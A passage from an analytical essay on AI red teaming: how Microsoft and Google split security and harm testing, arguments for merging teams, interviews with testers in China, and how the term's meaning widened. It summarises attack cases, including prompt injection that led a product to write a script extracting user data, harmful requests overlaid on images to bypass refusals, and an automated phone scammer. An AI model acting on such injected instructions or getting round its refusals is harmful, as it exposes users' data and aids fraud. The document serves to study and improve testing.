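Companies also differ over when testers may publish their findings. Google writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence", though it expects reasonable notice. Anthropic supports publication of security vulnerabilities once it has agreed the timing, but testers in its jailbreak programme sign a confidentiality agreement and may not disclose even a resolved jailbreak without consent. Secrecy makes sense for a technique that extracts information about biological weapons. There is much less reason to keep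 a bias secret, and publishing it would let other companies check their products for the same fault.

Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track problems such as abuse and hallucinations even when they can't promise a technical fix. They also recommend that companies share data with outside researchers, who could study how much harm occurs and when a company should step in. The same data could supply the real cases needed to calibrate a severity scale for harms.

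## Whether one team can do both jobs

A company that tests its AI products for both vulnerabilities and harms may involve three groups: a cyber red team, AI security testers who look for ways to attack a model or the product around it, and harm testers. Microsoft and Google have all three but organize them differently.

### How Microsoft and Google divide the work

Microsoft's AI Red Team does both AI security testing and harm testing. The company's cyber red team is separate, though the two increasingly work together. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the AI Red Team only identifies risks, and that product teams have the resources to fix them. The Office of Responsible AI helps the AI Red Team define the categories of harmful content it looks for.

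Microsoft also separates red teaming from benchmarking. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, so it can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, the red team explores what could go wrong and helps design tests for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give persuasion as an example. The newest models may be more persuasive than earlier chatbots, so the team asked how people might use them to cause harm.

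Google pairs its AI security testers with its cyber red team. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes a dedicated AI Red Team that imitates the same kinds of attacker as the older red team, from hostile states to malicious insiders, but concentrates on those who target AI. Some of its attacks require access to Google's internal systems. To tamper with a model's training data, for instance, testers might first have to break into one of them. The cyber red team can do that and give the AI specialists the access they need.

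Google has a Content Adversarial Red Team (CART), separate from its AI Red Team, that tests for harmful content. According to a Google job advertisement, CART is part of Trust and Safety, the department that fights abuse across products such as Search and Gmail. Google's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing, which the OECD publishes, also describes the two teams separately. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), CART completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents.

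Google's count works out to nearly one exercise a day, whereas Microsoft's AI Red Team reported just over 80 operations in almost four years. The comparison means little, because one Microsoft operation could cover several products and Google doesn't report the length or results of its exercises. Google says its content testers also simulate how malicious actors might misuse its systems, so it does not divide the work simply by whether a test involves an attacker.

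| Work | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks, software and staff | Cyber red team | Cyber red team |
| Testing AI products for vulnerabilities | AI Red Team | AI Red Team, which regularly works with the cyber red team |
| Testing AI products for harmful content | AI Red Team | CART, in Trust and Safety |
| Measuring harms | Responsible AI Measurement Team | Several evaluation efforts, including a Novel AI Testing team for new kinds of system |

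Microsoft mainly divides its testing between AI products and everything else, while Google mainly divides it between security and content. Neither division is strict. Google's AI Red Team, for example, uses threat intelligence and Trust and Safety's content testing to plan its attacks.

### Attackers take the weakest route

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, make the fullest argument for joining the teams. They see AI red teaming as cyber red teaming applied to a new kind of system, much as cyber red teams earlier adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. They want cyber red teams to gain AI expertise and AI red teams to gain security expertise until the two merge.

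They argue that a team that tests only the model, or only the software, is not imitating a real attacker. An AI product usually consists of one or more models inside many layers of conventional software, and an attacker who wants customer records will use whichever part lets him in. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A chatbot that can read order histories and a tool that sends email may each be harmless, but if the two are connected, a hidden instruction could make the chatbot email the histories to a stranger.

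Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation of this kind. The testers first used prompt injection, in a language that models handle less well, to identify a product's internal functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make the product write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it extracted private user data. A tester who knew only about models, or only about conventional software, might not have completed the attack.

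This is a good argument for putting AI security testers together with cyber specialists. It applies much less to harm testers, because it depends on there being an attacker. When an image generator draws most bosses as men, no attacker is looking for the weakest route into the system. The argument therefore supports Google's arrangement at least as well as Microsoft's.

Some harm testing benefits from an attacker's skills. In another of Microsoft's operations, testers checked whether a model that reads both text and images would help with illegal activities. It usually refused typed requests but often complied when they laid the same kind of request over an image as text. A content specialist who only typed questions would probably have passed the model. Attack skills matter much more for harms that users deliberately extract than for harms that reach people who asked an ordinary question.

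### Agents turn words into actions

A second reason to combine the work is that AI products increasingly take actions as well as write. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company builds a model into a product and lets it do things. In their view, a model by itself is not an attractive target unless the attacker wants to steal it, while an agent that can unlock a front door or order food is much more interesting.

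When a chatbot could only produce text, a company could treat a bad reply as a content problem and a break-in as a security problem. Agents blur this division. Bullwinkel and colleagues report testing whether a language model could run a telephone scam. They persuaded the model to accept the task, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that turned its text into speech and the victim's speech into text. The result was a proof of concept for an automated scammer. The danger came from the whole system, but a content team might have recorded only manipulative language, and a security team might have seen no vulnerability because nobody broke into anything.

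Some harms from AI agents are security matters, but others are not. If an agent screens job applications and rejects women more often than equally qualified men, its bias does more damage than a biased paragraph would, but no attacker is involved. Harm testers therefore need access to working products and their tools, including the permissions an agent will have. A company could give them this access in either a joint team or a separate one. Google's CART, for example, already tests agents.

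### Rules and habits from security

Sinha and colleagues also argue that AI red teaming lacks some of security's working practices, including rules of engagement, coordinated disclosure and the maintenance of shared tools. They say most open-source tools in AI are research code that few people maintain. Microsoft's PyRIT is at least a partial exception.

Google's rules allow its red teamers to attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They also may not access real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They keep a detailed log so that defenders can tell an exercise from a real attack, and afterwards the two sides can compare it with what the defenders noticed.

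To show the consequences of weak habits, Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let people extract training data from language models. The researchers who discovered it told OpenAI, which patched its models, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues say better coordination would "potentially" have prevented this.

A harm-testing team can adopt rules of engagement without joining a security department. Ordinary rules protect systems, staff and customers from the testers, but a harm-testing team would also need rules that protect the testers from the material, such as warnings, breaks and the right to decline a topic. Security teams have had less reason to write these. Gillespie and colleagues point out that a harm tester may have to spend the day thinking like a racist, a harasser or a sex trafficker, then read what the model produces. They warn of "moral injury",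 the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. Sinha and colleagues accept this and recommend that cyber red teams limit such exposure and provide recovery services.

### What the published studies cover

Sinha and colleagues support their case with a systematic review that several of them wrote, also in 2025. They sorted 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams by the stages of a red team engagement that each paper mentioned.

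The two groups of papers hardly overlapped. The cyber papers covered more stages, but none described a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers described exploiting one, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis, the exploitation of conventional software or the preparatory stage in which a team agrees its goals and rules. The review also found that the two communities mostly have their own researchers, conferences and resources.

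This is good evidence that the two literatures are separate. It is weaker evidence about what teams do, because a research paper on jailbreaks would not normally describe a planning meeting. Microsoft's operation against the video service shows that at least one AI red team works more broadly than the papers suggest. The chart's stages also come from security, so careful harm testing would look incomplete on it. For example, a tester who asks an image generator for pictures of an office has nothing to scan.

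Because each group covers what the other leaves out, Sinha and colleagues infer that a merged team would find more. The inference is reasonable for attacks that cross from software into a model or back, but their review doesn't establish it.

Sinha and colleagues also consider the opposing view that AI and software are fundamentally different. Its supporters want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI, and fear that security's structure would stifle a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems. That reply works for theft and sabotage, but not for harms that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot insulting a customer without provocation.

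The lack of a complete fix for language models is a poor reason to keep the teams apart, though it is a common objection to combining them. Security teams expect to fix what they find, but security specialists have also dealt for years with flaws that cannot be fully fixed. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers regard as impossible to patch in general. The protocol that routes traffic between networks on the internet is inherently insecure, and too many networks depend on it to replace it. In such cases the industry blocks the particular attacks it can, makes others harder to carry out and adds further layers of protection. Microsoft's break-fix cycles for harmful content are similar.

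### Different expertise

The simplest argument for separation is that the two jobs need different knowledge. Gillespie and colleagues write that employees who red team for their own company usually understand how models work but may have little training in language, culture, history, law or ethics, and that companies' incentives neither encourage nor reward such expertise. Even the more than 50 outside experts OpenAI brought in to test GPT-4 came mainly from cybersecurity and trust and safety.

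A company can deal with much of this by hiring, as Microsoft did when its AI Red Team took on harms. Sinha and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends multifunctional teams that look at how technical and social factors interact.

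Hiring doesn't settle who decides which products to test and for how long. If ten security engineers and one linguist make those decisions together, the linguist's concerns may get whatever time remains. A separate team of linguists and social scientists would set its own priorities, but fewer of its members would know how to get past a model's defences, as Microsoft's testers did with the image.

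### Harms without an attacker

Cyber red teams begin with an opponent. Fabian and Rosenblatt say Google's AI Red Team starts an exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. Sinha and colleagues recommend profiling likely attackers and prioritizing flaws by the size of the risk and how likely someone is to exploit them. They consider imitating an adversary the defining feature of red teaming.

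A tester who followed that advice strictly would never examine the biased image generator, or a chatbot that gives dieting advice to someone with an eating disorder, because nobody exploits either one. This objection is more serious than the lack of expertise, because it concerns the method and would still apply if the team hired social scientists.

Microsoft's answer is an ontology in which the imagined user can be benign. Gillespie and colleagues also describe red teamers who play a user with a history of eating disorders asking for dieting advice. Red teaming can therefore cover users who mean no harm, but it is harder to know how often it does. Microsoft's published chart sorts operations by the kind of damage testers looked for, regardless of the imagined user's intent. A team could do a lot of harm testing and still spend nearly all of it playing people who want the model to misbehave.

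A measurement team may be better suited than a red team to studying some harms that involve no attacker. A fairness audit, for example, depends more on a large, careful sample than on imagination. A red teamer might discover that a generator favours men for one kind of job, and a measurement team could then check a thousand jobs. If a company already has a measurement team, it matters less which department the red teamer belongs to.

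### Whose problems come first

Critics of joined teams also worry that security work would crowd out fairness work. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cyber red teaming has mainly been concerned with damage to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. A biased product may do its maker no such damage for years. Where vulnerabilities have severity ratings and harms do not, a manager with too few testers can easily justify assigning them to vulnerabilities.

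The UK institute that Leal discusses, an example from government, changed its name and dropped bias from its scope in 2025 to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI in weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

The case shows that a body can suddenly lose the fairness part of its work once security becomes its purpose. Ministers made that decision for a public institute whose remit they control, so the case does not show that security testers push fairness aside when they share a team. A separate body would not have been safe either, because a government that does not want to pay for bias testing can close a small institute as easily as it can narrow the remit of a large one. Narrowing the remit is defensible if another body takes up the work, but if none does, some people will have nobody to handle their complaints.

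Harm testing makes up a growing share of Microsoft's red-team operations, however, which is some evidence that a team founded by security specialists need not neglect harms. The growth may partly reflect a change in Microsoft's products.

### Harms that affected people recognise

Gillespie and colleagues argue that platform employees often underestimated harms to groups they didn't belong to, and this argument applies to red teams as well. They quote OpenAI's explanation that it starts "with an initial hypothesis of which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusts from there. If nobody on the team has experienced a harm, it may never appear among the hypotheses. Employees may also be unable to refuse a request to test, and may be unable to speak publicly about what they found without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

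Gillespie and colleagues cite *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief that Friedler, Singh and colleagues wrote in October 2023 for Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. The brief argues that a company's red team can be only one of several ways to hold the company to account. Gillespie and colleagues use it to support the point that a social expert inside a company still works for the company, and so may have conflicting incentives.

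One response is to bring in the public. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. The organisers removed technical barriers so that beginners, including children, could take part. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethicist, has argued that people of different backgrounds are essential for testing on subjects such as race, gender and class. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a summary of a report on the subject, describes a similar case for public participation and for attention to who holds power over the testing.

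Gillespie and colleagues warn that participation can become exploitative when it asks marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation, particularly when nobody pays them. Volunteers also depend on companies to give them access to the models and to act on what they find. Ordinary users can report bad replies, for instance with ChatGPT's "thumbs down" button, but Gillespie and colleagues say it isn't clear how this feedback reaches the designers.

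This is a strong argument against relying on employees alone, but not really one for separate teams, because a content team made up of employees would have the same blind spots as a combined one. Microsoft's plan to bring outside specialists into its red teaming addresses the objection more directly than reorganising its own staff could.

### Interviews with red teamers in China

There is little research on how companies treat red teams. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI, or worked closely with it. Some tested their own company's products, some worked for outside firms and some were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. The study is mainly about harm testing because it excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users.

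Ren and colleagues identify three pressures, which they call organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy". Resistance came mostly from timing. Red teaming began after the software was finished in eleven cases and just before release in four. By then, a serious finding meant expensive rework. One participant said that by the fifth day of testing his boss had hinted that the team should let the defenders win.

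Another participant had tested a weather prediction product. His team got it to produce false disaster warnings with entertaining details, which managers thought might be useful for promotion on social media. The team later broke into the system behind the product and paused its weather sensors. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The project had found both misinformation and a security vulnerability, but it is hard to see how either a joined or a separate team would have done better under those managers.

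Testers' inertia came from being too close to the developers. One participant said that testers who know how a model was trained look for faults where the developers expect them. Another said his manager told the team to skip attacks documented online because the engineers would already have fixed them. That assumption is risky because language models often remain vulnerable to known attacks. These accounts support separating testers from developers, which is a different matter from separating security testing from harm testing.

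Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean doing just enough to satisfy regulators. One tester of a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. An engineer at an online shopping company said it would aim to be "the second least" compliant company. So harm testing can be reduced to a checklist even when it isn't competing with security work.

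The interviews also complicate the argument about expertise, because they suggest that outside experts need to work with people who know how users respond to the product. A company that was building a therapy chatbot asked psychologists for help, and they suggested standard questionnaires. These work in a clinic, but users found them confusing or unsatisfactory when a chatbot asked the questions, and the team had to shorten them.

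Rank also mattered. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Most participants' companies gave no formal psychological support to people who read or watched harmful material. One participant said that as men left or moved to other work, managers gave the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography to women. A company that adds harm testing to a security team could repeat this pattern if it treats the new work as less prestigious.

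Seventeen interviews are enough to show that these pressures exist and how they operate, but not how common they are, especially as the researchers found participants through social media and personal recommendations. Some of the totals cover only 15 people, apparently because the researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The long keyword lists may also be partly due to China's rules on online content. Most importantly, Ren and colleagues did not compare joined teams with separate ones, and their findings are about how much power testers have, which is a problem for both.

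### One team, one process or one owner

People arguing over "one team" mix up three decisions that a company can make separately. The first is whether the same people look for both vulnerabilities and harms. The second is whether both kinds of finding go through the same process, with common rules, records and deadlines. The third is whether one person or committee is responsible for what happens to every finding.

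Microsoft's AI Red Team looks for both security and responsible-AI problems, but other groups take over once it has found a problem. Microsoft calls the steps mapping, measuring and managing. Testers record both kinds of finding in one ontology, but the process differs from the severity rating onward.

Google has separate teams, but reviewers can consider their results together at a later stage. According to its progress report, a launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, and applications go through central expert reviews. If the same reviewers see the results of both the AI Red Team and CART, they can weigh a data leak against a harmful reply even though different people found them. Outsiders cannot check how evenly they do so.

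Suppose a joined team finds that the shop's chatbot can leak order histories and sometimes encourages self-harm. If security engineers must fix the leak by a deadline but the self-harm problem only goes on a list of suggested improvements, the joined team has done little for a distressed customer. Two separate teams would protect that customer better if they reported to a manager who could delay the launch for either problem.

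Most of the arguments bear mainly on one of the three decisions. Attackers combine methods, which is a reason for AI and cyber specialists to work side by side, at least in some operations. The arguments for rules of engagement and disclosure concern process, as does the complaint that testing comes too late. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes testing the whole system throughout development as well as testing the model, and Ren and colleagues also want red teaming to start early, before design changes become too expensive. Crowding out and managerial resistance are mainly problems of ownership, because they depend on whether somebody with authority has to answer for harms as well as vulnerabilities.

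A shared owner also creates a risk, because an executive who answers for both kinds of testing and for the launch date can dismiss every finding. Ren and colleagues' weather product is a warning of this. It would be safer to make someone outside the product team responsible, and to require a written reason for releasing a product with a known fault of either kind.

### What a fair comparison would need

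None of these works compares a joined team with separate teams on the same product. Sinha and colleagues argued a position, Gillespie and colleagues wrote an essay, and Ren and colleagues conducted interviews. Microsoft's and Google's own figures don't allow the comparison either, since the companies count different things and test different products.

To run such a comparison, a company might plant ten vulnerabilities and ten harmful behaviours in a test product, then give a combined team of six and two separate teams of three the same total hours. It would count how many planted faults of each kind the combined team and the separate teams found, and how many the engineers then fixed. It would need several teams of each sort, because otherwise one talented tester could decide the result.

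The method would suit vulnerabilities better than harms. Engineers can plant a known flaw or train a known bias into a model, but they can't plant a harm nobody has thought of, which is the kind that most concerns Gillespie and colleagues. The company would also need people from affected groups to use the product, and would have to count the harms they noticed that the teams had missed.

A cheaper method is to have two teams test the same real product independently and estimate the total number of problems from the overlap between their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If one team found 20 problems and the other 15, with 5 in common, the estimate would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60 problems. Together the teams would have found 30 of them, so about half would still be undiscovered.

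That calculation assumes both teams are equally likely to find any given problem. A security team and a harm team look in different places, so their findings would overlap little and the estimate would probably be too high. The calculation would work better with two joined teams, or with two harm teams whose members came from different backgrounds. Even then, the count would not include problems that neither team could recognise.

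## How "red teaming" came to mean almost any adversarial probing

Until about 2022, people in computer security usually used "red team" to mean a group that emulated attackers. AI researchers have since used the term for biologists questioning a model about weapons, members of the public trying to trick a chatbot, and programs that send thousands of stored prompts. Red teaming now covers harms as well as vulnerabilities, though many people use the term more narrowly to mean typing prompts into a chatbot.

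### The language-model papers of 2022

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models". One language model wrote questions for a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher model, and a scoring program picked out the harmful answers. The researchers looked for offensive text, leaked data, inappropriate contact details and bias against groups. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in its October 2023 brief *What is red teaming?* that the machine-written questions drew out offensive replies at least as well as questions people had written for earlier studies.

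Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to get harmful replies from its models, and published 38,961 of their attacks. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

Both projects kept the security idea of trying to make a system fail but dropped most of the rest. Nobody imitated a particular opponent or broke into a network, and there were no defenders who might notice an attack. An offensive sentence counted as a success, and in DeepMind's method a program carried out the attacks. Brundage and colleagues had urged AI developers to borrow red teaming four years earlier, but they had hostile opponents in mind.

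### DEF CON, August 2023

The public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference made this usage familiar outside the laboratories. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the contest in an article that year. The White House co-hosted the event, and participants tested eight language models from several companies. One task was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to make it reveal a fake credit card number.

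A pupil doing homework could get a wrong answer by accident, while revealing a credit card number is a breach of confidentiality. The contest's organisers called both red teaming because participants attempted both by typing. CSET notes that some of them acknowledged that their use of "AI red-teaming" was ambiguous.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the executive order

The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, admitted in its brief that there was "a lack of clarity" about the term. It defined red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". Adding "capabilities" was important because a model can have a dangerous ability without ever writing anything offensive. The phrase "infrastructural threats" kept security in scope, though the definition doesn't mention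 an adversary.

The Frontier Model Forum illustrated the definition with one exercise from each of those four members, and none of the descriptions includes an attack on infrastructure. The exercises also differ in what would count as a finding. In 2023 Anthropic taught biosecurity experts to jailbreak its models and spent more than 150 hours with them to learn whether a model could help someone do biological harm. It reasoned that one alarming reply proves little, because real harm would need precise and reliable information across many tasks. In DeepMind's work on Gopher, a single offensive reply counted as a finding.

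The US government adopted a still broader definition in October 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. It described the work as most often done by dedicated red teams using "adversarial methods". Its examples of flaws began with "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so a test for bias now fitted a government definition of red teaming.

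The White House's executive order on AI said red teaming was "most often" performed by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, which allows for exceptions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* concluded that the definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. The order also said the testing was often done in collaboration with developers, whereas a cyber red team usually gives the defenders no warning.

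President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as "now defunct" in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, still repeats the order's main phrases in its working definition, which describes structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, in controlled environments and with the developers' help.

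### Later official definitions

In July 2024 NIST published its Generative AI Profile, which advises organisations on managing the risks of generative AI. Testing before deployment was one of the four subjects its working group concentrated on. According to Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, the profile strongly recommends red teaming both before and after deployment and across 12 categories of risk. On that reading, red teaming had become a general way of looking for problems with a model, and security flaws were only one kind.

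*AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treats it as one part of AI testing. This definition doesn't mention an adversary, but it adds a requirement that the testers come from outside. Read literally, it would exclude the tests that Microsoft's AI Red Team runs on Microsoft's own products.

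Some later documents use the term more narrowly. NIST (2025) ran a pilot evaluation that treated model testing, red teaming and field testing as three kinds of work, and combined their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines red teaming in its glossary as a "structured adversarial exercise" in which human or automated testers try to elicit harmful, unsafe or policy-violating behaviour. This definition restores the adversarial element but leaves out attacks on the surrounding infrastructure.

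### Too much prompting

In its 2023 article, CSET objected that red teaming had come to mean "prompt hacking", which it thought closer to stress testing than to a cyber red team's work. It pointed out that many AI systems, such as programs that spot fraudulent payments, don't take instructions in ordinary language. An attacker could also steal a model, tamper with its training data or take information through a connected tool. CSET concluded that the narrow sense favoured AI safety over AI security.

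The objection fits the public idea of red teaming better than the companies' practice. CSET itself cites accounts from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia that cover much more than prompts. Google's included attempts to copy a model and to plant hidden triggers in one, and Nvidia's included tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined failure.

Prompt hacking also doesn't cover all of safety. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who build or use red-teaming datasets. They argue that the field usually pictures a threat as a malicious person trying to break the system, which they think sidelines harms such as racial stereotyping or the poor treatment of some dialects. Someone who equates red teaming with jailbreaks can therefore overlook both the security of the servers and the harms that arise in benign use.

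### Too late in development

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta describe red teaming as a critical thinking exercise that challenges a plan's assumptions. They argue that companies miss its point when they test "something that has already been built". They want red teaming at seven stages, from a system's conception to its retirement, as well as in tests of the model.

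At the earliest stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might be harmed if the project succeeded. At the design stage, it would ask how people might rely on the system too much. If a shop were planning a chatbot, the team might ask what would happen if a distressed customer confided in the chatbot. A tester who first sees the chatbot a week before launch can find harmful replies but can hardly suggest that the shop build something else.

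This is good advice, and the interviews Ren and colleagues conducted in China show the trouble that late testing causes. The historical claim is weaker, because red teams have tested finished systems for about as long as they have worked with computers. The Defense Science Board counted surrogate adversaries as well as devil's advocates among red teams, and the Air Force's evaluators attacked Multics when it was a working operating system.

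Majumdar and his co-authors would widen the term further, to include red teaming by managers, lawyers and risk staff. But a company's ethics committee might reasonably say that it already asks the same questions under another name.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues tried to find out what people were actually doing when they said they were red teaming. One of the authors, Sinha, later helped to make the case for merging AI and cyber red teams. They examined six exercises, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the DEF CON contest. They found that the exercises differed in four main ways:

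- **Purpose.** One of the Claude exercises looked for risks to national security, while most of the others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.
- **Target.** Some testers worked on a bare model and others on a finished product. Some could only send it messages, while others had versions without safeguards or full access to its internal parameters.
- **Setting.** Crowdworkers and conference visitors had less than an hour per task. Two of the exercises that used experts went on for six or seven months.
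- **Resulting decisions.** Only half the organisers published examples of what they had found, and there was no standard for reporting fixes. Every exercise uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

Feffer and colleagues relied on public reports, so a company that did more than it disclosed would look worse than it was. But the organisers of all six exercises called their own work red teaming, so the differences between the exercises are good evidence that the term had no settled meaning.

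"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" sorted 104 research papers by the risk each one studied. Sixty-nine covered what it calls dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harmful. Nineteen covered consentive risks, such as leaking private data, which it treats as unacceptable to everyone. Fourteen covered both kinds and two covered neither. The methods also varied, with people using AI tools to find failures in 42 papers and working by hand in 20. Another 28 attacked a particular part of a model or its training, and 14 used a program that kept changing a prompt until something went wrong.

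The papers are weaker evidence than the exercises of how people use the term "red teaming". Feffer and colleagues searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming" and included jailbreak research because they thought it similar in spirit, so some of the variety comes from their own broad use of the term.

They also conclude that researchers have put too much effort into dissentive risks, partly because attempts to reduce them have made some models refuse harmless requests. Those refusals are a problem, but people who disagree about the definition of hate speech can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't attack its users.

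"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" argues that companies and officials who present red teaming as the answer to every risk come close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much. The paper also examines public comments that NIST collected on the 2023 executive order on AI, and concludes that talk of red teaming did more to calm regulators than to solve a particular problem.

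### How researchers use the term in 2026

Practitioners still describe red teaming in different ways. Ren and colleagues interviewed testers in China, and those at firms that tested other companies' products talked about simulating attacks to detect technical risks. A risk manager described red teaming as "testing in advance to avoid AI output harmful content", which is close to content moderation.

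Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found a different split among 22 people who had built or reused red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Twenty saw red teaming as searching an enormous number of possible prompts for those that cause a failure. The other two saw it as detecting unacceptable content. One of the two had studied conversations in which users tried to get a social chatbot to produce hate speech, and said the work could count as either red teaming or hate-speech research.

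Nineteen of the 22 participants studied single exchanges, although harm to a distressed user may build up over many messages. Most participants were academics, and only three came from industry. The researchers left out datasets about security exploits when they recruited, so by 2026 a study of red teaming could exclude computer security from the start.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming from major conferences. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful reply. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever program judged the replies to determine what counted as harmful.

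*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026), by three researchers at the Indian technology company Infosys, shows how broadly the term "red teaming" is now used. The researchers describe a typical automated set-up in which one model attacks, another responds and a third judges the response. But their list of datasets used in red teaming includes SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety that a model answers without being attacked. They recognise the difference and call SafetyBench complementary to jailbreak tests.

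### Red teaming and benchmarking

A benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts, so people can run it on different systems and compare the results. Red teamers try to find out whether and how a system can fail, and they can change their approach after every reply. If a chatbot refuses a request in English but wavers in Portuguese, a red teamer will try more Portuguese, whereas a benchmark with only English prompts would miss this weakness.

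Srivastava and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past a range of recent defences more than 90% of the time, although tests with fixed prompts had put the success rate near zero. Also, if developers train a new version of a model on a benchmark's prompts, its score improves whether or not the model has become safer.

A red team's success rate doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into a failure, because testers choose their prompts to cause trouble. The trials glossary describes red teaming as "adversarial rather than population-representative". If testers break a chatbot in 30% of their attempts, the share of customers who have the same experience could still be below one in a thousand.

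Qualitative probing and quantitative testing inform each other. Microsoft built larger sets of test prompts from examples its experts found in Bing Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. They add that automation "blur[s] the line" between the two, since a program now often writes the attacks and another judges the replies. They call all such methods "red teaming" themselves, while complaining that people use the term too broadly.

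The confusion matters most when researchers treat a red team's results as a score. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreak that worked on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the replies were judged by a set of rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked weaker instead of Sonnet. They also warn against ranking a model's weaknesses by subject, because the prompts about adult content might be a much easier test than those about hate.

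Wan and colleagues found the same problem when they ran eight automated judges from the papers they had reviewed on identical replies. For 520 replies from Llama 3, a Meta model, one judge gave a success rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%. A researcher labelling the replies by hand got 5.0%. Some judges counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, while others counted only text that could plausibly do harm. When the model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two classed it as a joke. The 5.0% is only a reference point, because one person did all the labelling.

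### The case for a broad term

The Defense Science Board was already using "red teaming" broadly in 2003, so the term was never as precise as some critics imply. The same testers at Microsoft were looking for both security flaws and responsible-AI harms, which gave the company a practical reason to call AI red teaming an "umbrella term". A strict security definition would also have given companies an easy excuse not to test for bias.

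In all six broad exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They accept that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea" for many ways of reducing harm, and object mainly when people offer it as a complete solution.

CSET also welcomed the term's popularity, because a contest like the one at DEF CON can teach the public why AI needs testing. *Reality Check* (2025) also argues for public red teaming. Participants need no expertise in attacks, and they may use a product in ways experts wouldn't think of or notice failures in their own language and culture. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which supports public exercises too, concedes that AI red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". It suggests that the common aim is coverage, meaning a view of all the harms a system might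 cause. A broad term suits that aim, though no exercise could find every harm.

### Five borderline cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on cases where people might disagree. Suppose that:

- a company's own staff run 500 stored harmful requests through its chatbot and count the refusals;
- the same staff use an automated tool, such as PyRIT, in which one model keeps adjusting its attacks on another;
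- a customer asks an image generator for 50 pictures of a boss and counts the men;
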